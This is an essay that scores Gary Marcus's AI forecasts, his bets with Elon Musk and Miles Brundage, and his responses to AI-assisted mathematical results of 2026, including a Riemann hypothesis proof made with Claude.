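Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 into high, medium and low confidence, a clear improvement on the tweet. He also listed some earlier misses, including that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round, let alone one that valued it at over $150 billion. He called his forecast that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment "overstated", and said AI-generated misinformation had done less damage than he had feared.

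A year later Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. The clearest ones do check out:

- He said there would be no AGI in 2025, and there was none. This was a safe bet for most people, though Musk had predicted otherwise.
- He expected AI agents to be "endlessly hyped" but unreliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, agreed that they fell short, and described ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Coding agents were the exception, and coding turned out to be a large one.
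- He said AI would replace less than 10 per cent of the workforce. It came nowhere near that, and Todd could still find no large effect on employment in October 2026.

The score of 16 out of 17 leaves out the predictions Marcus was less sure of. He wrote with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. By August he was putting OpenAI's valuation at $300–500 billion, at least double the figure that had surprised him in 2024. He suggested with low confidence that no model would make a huge leap across the board in 2025, and GPT-5's reception proved him right.

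Many of the 17 were forecasts that a known problem would continue. Marcus said hallucinations, reasoning errors and copyright lawsuits would all still be there in December, and they were. These predictions deserve a high score, but they don't distinguish him from an optimist who expected both very rapid progress and lawsuits.

For 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, that domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product", that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would increase, and that AI would become an issue in the US midterm elections. With under four weeks of the year left, the first prediction still stands, because models cannot design a useful evaluation for METR and so do not match people across the full range of mental tasks.

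His financial prediction looks much worse. He wrote that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. Anthropic has since gone public in what Newsroom America called a blockbuster offering. But Marcus had added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so a crash could confirm his prediction but rising prices can't refute it. His last prediction was that this set of predictions would do less well than the previous year's, because the field had become more open to new ideas and so was more likely to make real progress.

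### A dataset of 2,218 claims

Marcus had told Habryka that he would gladly answer a "serious, balanced investigation" of his predictions over many years. In March 2026 Dave Goldblatt, a programmer, tried to automate one. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, he took 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, extracted 2,218 claims he considered testable, and had AI models judge them against the evidence as of 2 March.

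Claude and ChatGPT assessed the claims separately. Claude marked each claim as supported, mixed or contradicted, using its own judgment. ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and checked them against documents from AI companies, and Goldblatt then reconciled the results. No human verified the verdicts, and Claude gave no reasons or sources for its own. When a reader on the forum Hacker News asked why Claude had accepted a claim that Tesla's product names might cause deaths, Goldblatt conceded, "Right now it's just 'Claude said so.'" In the same discussion, which frontpage reproduces, he agreed that the dataset was closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

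Where the evidence allowed a judgment, Marcus was right more often than wrong. He did best when he pointed to specific technical faults, such as security vulnerabilities. Claude found 57 per cent of his 120 claims about hallucinations supported. His 63 forecasts of a financial bubble did much worse, with 41 per cent contradicted. Goldblatt said the evidence "pushes back hardest" against the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which Marcus had made more and more often even as the contradictions accumulated.

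An overall percentage from such a collection means little, because it depends on how many easy claims a writer makes. Among the claims marked as supported, another reader found "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", which nobody disputes. A critic who makes nine safe claims for every bold one, and is right only about the safe ones, is 90 per cent accurate, even though anyone who acted on the bold claims lost money.

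Repetition also distorts the count. Marcus's 120 claims about hallucinations are mostly one observation repeated, not 120 separate successes. His single forecast about the bubble, which hasn't come true but still might, counts against him each time he made it. The dataset is more useful for showing which subjects he gets right than how often he is right.

### How other forecasters did

It is fairer to compare him with other people who faced the same uncertainty. In October 2026 Todd looked back at 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who expected what they promised within six months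 to arrive in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one such problem, with Claude's help in November 2026.

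Marcus therefore underestimated AI along with many other people, many of them experts. The comparison still hurts his case, because he has spent these years arguing that the field overestimates itself. Nobody can score him the way Todd scored himself either, because Marcus's yearly lists give levels of confidence but hardly any probabilities or target scores.

They also leave out what he said between lists. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

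## Bets with fixed terms and the mathematical proofs of 2026

### The offer to Elon Musk

Marcus has proposed several bets, whose written terms leave less room for argument than a yearly list. At the end of May 2022, a day after Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus offered in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. Marcus and Davis had listed five things they said AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, reliably write long bug-free programs, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed at least three.

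The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and within hours other experts had raised the pool to $500,000. The writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the website of the Long Now Foundation, which he co-founded. Musk never replied. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) told him to take the bet or admit that his forecasts were "off-the-cuff hunches".

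In June 2024 Marcus added the condition that a single system must do all three tasks, which made the bet harder for him to lose. But he marked it as a later clarification, nobody had accepted the offer, and the original letter already said the point was to test the "general" in AGI.

He has since offered Musk $1 million bets against both of Musk's later forecasts, for the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the first bet to $10 million. Musk ignored both offers, and would have lost the first bet.

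Marcus accuses Musk of "quietly" pushing back the date. Musk's newer forecast leaves out physical work but requires superhuman skill at everything else, so the two differ. Still, Musk missed his deadline and announced another without mentioning the first. Marcus has done something similar with financial forecasts, though he has published some of his misses. In July 2024 he fully expected the generative AI bubble to begin bursting within 12 months. It did not, and he later named 2025 as the year of the peak.

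### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, sets out their bet on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both have promised to donate their own sum whatever happens, so the result decides who picks the charities.

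Brundage is risking ten times as much as Marcus, so he needs to be about 91 per cent sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile (20,000 divided by 22,000), while Marcus needs only a 9 per cent chance. The bet therefore shows that Brundage was very confident, but it is weak evidence of what Marcus believed, and he asked readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

The threshold favours Marcus because AI can fail only two of the ten tasks, and three of them are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. AI must therefore succeed at at least one of these three. In January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. They also gave a 96 per cent chance that more than two of the achievements he had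 proposed to Musk would happen before 2030, which suggests that he would probably have lost that bet if Musk had accepted it.

The Brundage list keeps four of the five Musk tasks and drops the cooking. Here is where all 11 tasks stand in December 2026:

| Task | Bet | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its characters and conflicts | Both | Untested | No known test covers the full Brundage terms, which include jokes, plot twists and spoilers |
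| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Both | Untested | Metaculus gave 99 per cent for success before 2030, but a forecast is not a test |
| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Musk | Not met | The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1 per cent as productive as a person |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Both | Not met | The best public models that METR tested complete 27-hour tasks only half the time |
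| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Both | Untested | AI has written millions of lines of Lean, but there is no known run of the 20-paper test described below |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | Brundage | Untested | Marcus says models still make things up, but cites no test of this task |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Brundage | Untested | Good scores on a few small games would not cover "almost any" |
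| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Brundage | Untested | No known test of the whole task |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Brundage | Not met | No AI-written book has that reputation |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Brundage | Not met | No AI-written screenplay has that reputation |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | Brundage | Untested | Many proofs of 2026 needed little human help, but no judge has said whether any of them qualifies |

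In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He is right that AI has not demonstrably completed any of them on the agreed terms. But most are untested, and under the bet's terms the judges must not count a task as a failure just because nobody has tried it. They must decide whether it is technically feasible at modest cost (about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work). Marcus gave no test results for the novel, the film or the legal brief, although he could easily have tried all three. AI can probably already do some of the easier tasks, but doing eight would be much harder.

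The terms of the proof task have changed the most. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original wording, so Marcus and Brundage made the task easier for AI. AI must now translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only results that are already in formal libraries or within easy reach of them, and get all 20 right. The Musk version still covers "arbitrary" proofs. Traders on Manifold's prediction market *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* have put the chance at about 82 per cent. That market counts 75 per cent of new mathematics preprints as enough, and one trader pointed out that an average mathematics PhD couldn't do it.

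Lean code that a computer accepts must also express the same argument as the written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. They showed that OpenAI's Lean proof did not match the written one.

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said in July 2026 that Marcus's predictions were poor but admirably falsifiable. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, discussing the Musk offer in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, asked what such a bet is worth "when the goalposts are being ever moved". He complained that critics require AI to reason like a human as well as perform like one. He also thought it a mistake to dwell on reliability, because a model can make ten attempts in seconds and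 one of them may be excellent.

The first complaint hardly applies to these bets, since a system could win without reasoning like a person. The second does apply, because several tasks require reliability. But people reasonably expect that of a lawyer or a programmer, and Marcus included the requirement in the terms from the start. A published list is also the best available protection against the fault Hoel describes, since anyone can see when Marcus changes it.

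### The dispute over "neurosymbolic"

Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who worked on AI for mathematics at Google, was forecasting a "supermathematician" about five years ago, according to Fortune (2026). In October 2026 he reminded people of a bet from 2022, but its exact terms are unclear, so it can't be scored like the other two. Litt's bet ended more clearly when he conceded in 2026 that AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports.

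Marcus's critics have focused on how he explains such successes. The entrepreneur Siqi Chen accused him of relabelling formal verification as "symbolic AI" to claim credit for it. If Chen is right, the reattribution is unfair because Marcus widened the category after the result.

Marcus called for hybrids long before 2022, in his 2001 book and again in 2018. When Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Marcus welcomed them as such hybrids in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024). In AlphaProof, a language model suggests steps for a search through formal proofs, and Lean verifies the proofs.

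It was fair to call AlphaProof "neuro-symbolic". DeepMind had used the term for the first AlphaGeometry, and researchers in the field use it for systems in which a proof assistant checks an LLM's output. In 2023 Marcus and the AI researcher Doug Lenat had also proposed using a formal reasoning system to vet what LLMs produce. Chen's charge therefore doesn't hold for AlphaProof.

The accusation has more force against Marcus's recent wording. In 2024 he described Lean as a "(symbolic) proof assistant system", which is accurate. In November 2026 he called it a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system". Lean can fill in small steps automatically, but it mainly checks proofs that something else has to find first. Calling it a solving system gives the symbolic part more credit than his earlier description did.

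Calling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, neurosymbolic stretches the word further. After its source code leaked, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line component containing a big set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and he put Code Interpreter, which lets a chatbot run programs, in the same category. In May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and declared "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

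But if ordinary program code makes a system neurosymbolic, nearly every AI product qualifies, because every chatbot needs some. The code also doesn't explain the improvement by itself, since GPT-2 would not become a useful programmer inside the same 500,000 lines. Measuring how much the code contributes would require varying it and the model separately, and Marcus cites no such comparison.

"Complete vindication" also goes further than his own essay, which called a hybrid only the starting point of the plan he published in 2020. The plan also called for better knowledge, reasoning and world models. By his account, the hybrid had arrived but the other three had not. His original argument was instead about whether a network could represent a rule internally. The network in the f(x) = x experiment could not, and giving it a calculator would not have changed that.

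Replying to a critic later in May, Marcus (2026) predicted that people would soon forget they had ever argued against neurosymbolic tools. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen correctly pointed out that connectionists, who model the mind as a neural network, had foreseen networks using external symbols. In 1986 David Rumelhart and his colleagues, who were leading connectionists, discussed how people multiply large numbers with pencil and paper, and argued that a network could work through such problems by manipulating symbols outside itself.

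Some of Marcus's opponents did reject hybrids. He quotes LeCun as "very skeptical" of neurosymbolic approaches because LeCun thinks logical reasoning is incompatible with the way neural networks learn. But that objection is to building logic into the network, and a model that sends its work to Lean doesn't need logic built in. Both schools expected something like today's systems, so the success of these systems can't show that one school was right and the other wrong. The word "neurosymbolic" has become very broad, and Belle and Marcus themselves call the field a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

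### The Riemann hypothesis

The dispute resumed over the most famous result of the year, Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus praised the achievement but argued that people were misinterpreting it. He wrote that AI had not proved the hypothesis alone and, as far as he could tell, could not have. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and "a brilliant mathematician with brilliant instincts" had driven the process.

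Alpöge's statement, which Marcus linked to, partly supports this. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe". He says there were tens of such moments and describes one, in which Claude proposed a crucial length for a chain of mathematical transformations. Marcus's account includes the guidance but leaves out how far Claude then surpassed Alpöge.

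The guidance point is not a new standard. The Brundage bet had specified "little or no human involvement" nearly two years earlier, so under those terms Marcus can fairly refuse to count the Riemann proof. Other results of 2026 are harder to set aside on this ground:

- In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made about distances between points in the plane. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) credits the solution to a computer and not a human, and quotes the mathematician Noga Alon calling it "spectacular". Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called it "Clearly impressive".
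- On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, by the count of DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, who regard the release as pollution of the literature. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes.

In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), Marcus said that the October system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or only a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The complaint was fair, and five weeks later nobody had run the strictest Lean checks on many of the results. But the release makes it difficult to argue that AI generally needs human guidance to do original mathematics. Hundreds of lesser problems apparently needed very little,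 though Marcus may be right that the Riemann hypothesis needed Alpöge.

Marcus also wrote that the proof was 250,000 pages long, "hardly elegant" and, as far as he had heard, had introduced no new techniques or concepts. The page count was correct, but Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument quickly, and a 76,000-line Lean version appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who ran his own computer checks, confirmed that version too. Marcus was wrong about the lack of new ideas. In his statement, Alpöge described one of the two ideas he combined as "new and shocking", and said that simple, new ideas from Fourier analysis led to the main argument.

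Marcus had a stronger argument about the resources that Alpöge and Claude used. They relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people built over several years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like it, and a computer cannot certify a diagnosis the way it can certify a proof.

Not every result depended on Lean. In July Alpöge and Claude refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps built from polynomials. The determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space near each point. The conjecture implies that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place. Fortune reports that their map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three points to the same place. Anyone can check that with basic algebra software, without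 a library of formal mathematics. So Marcus's emphasis on answers that can be checked is better supported than his emphasis on Lean.

He added that he had predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He linked to a post on X without quoting it, but he did make that forecast in Fortune in February 2025, well before these proofs. He was right that mathematics would benefit most, but he underestimated how far it would progress. Davis's *Writings for a general audience* lists an April 2025 essay with Marcus, "Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated", published three months before Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast. Few others did much better. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035.

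Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that mathematical proofs can be checked. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. If so, AI that succeeds only in fields where results can be checked could still have enormous consequences. Marcus instead wrote about the stock market, where Anthropic's shares had barely moved. The share price is relevant to his forecasts of a bubble, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic's models can do.

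Finally, he compared the proof to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, "an absolutely amazing use of brute force" that did not generalize to much else. The comparison is poor because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model. Earlier in 2026, Marcus had called the programming agent built on Claude the biggest advance in AI since the LLM.
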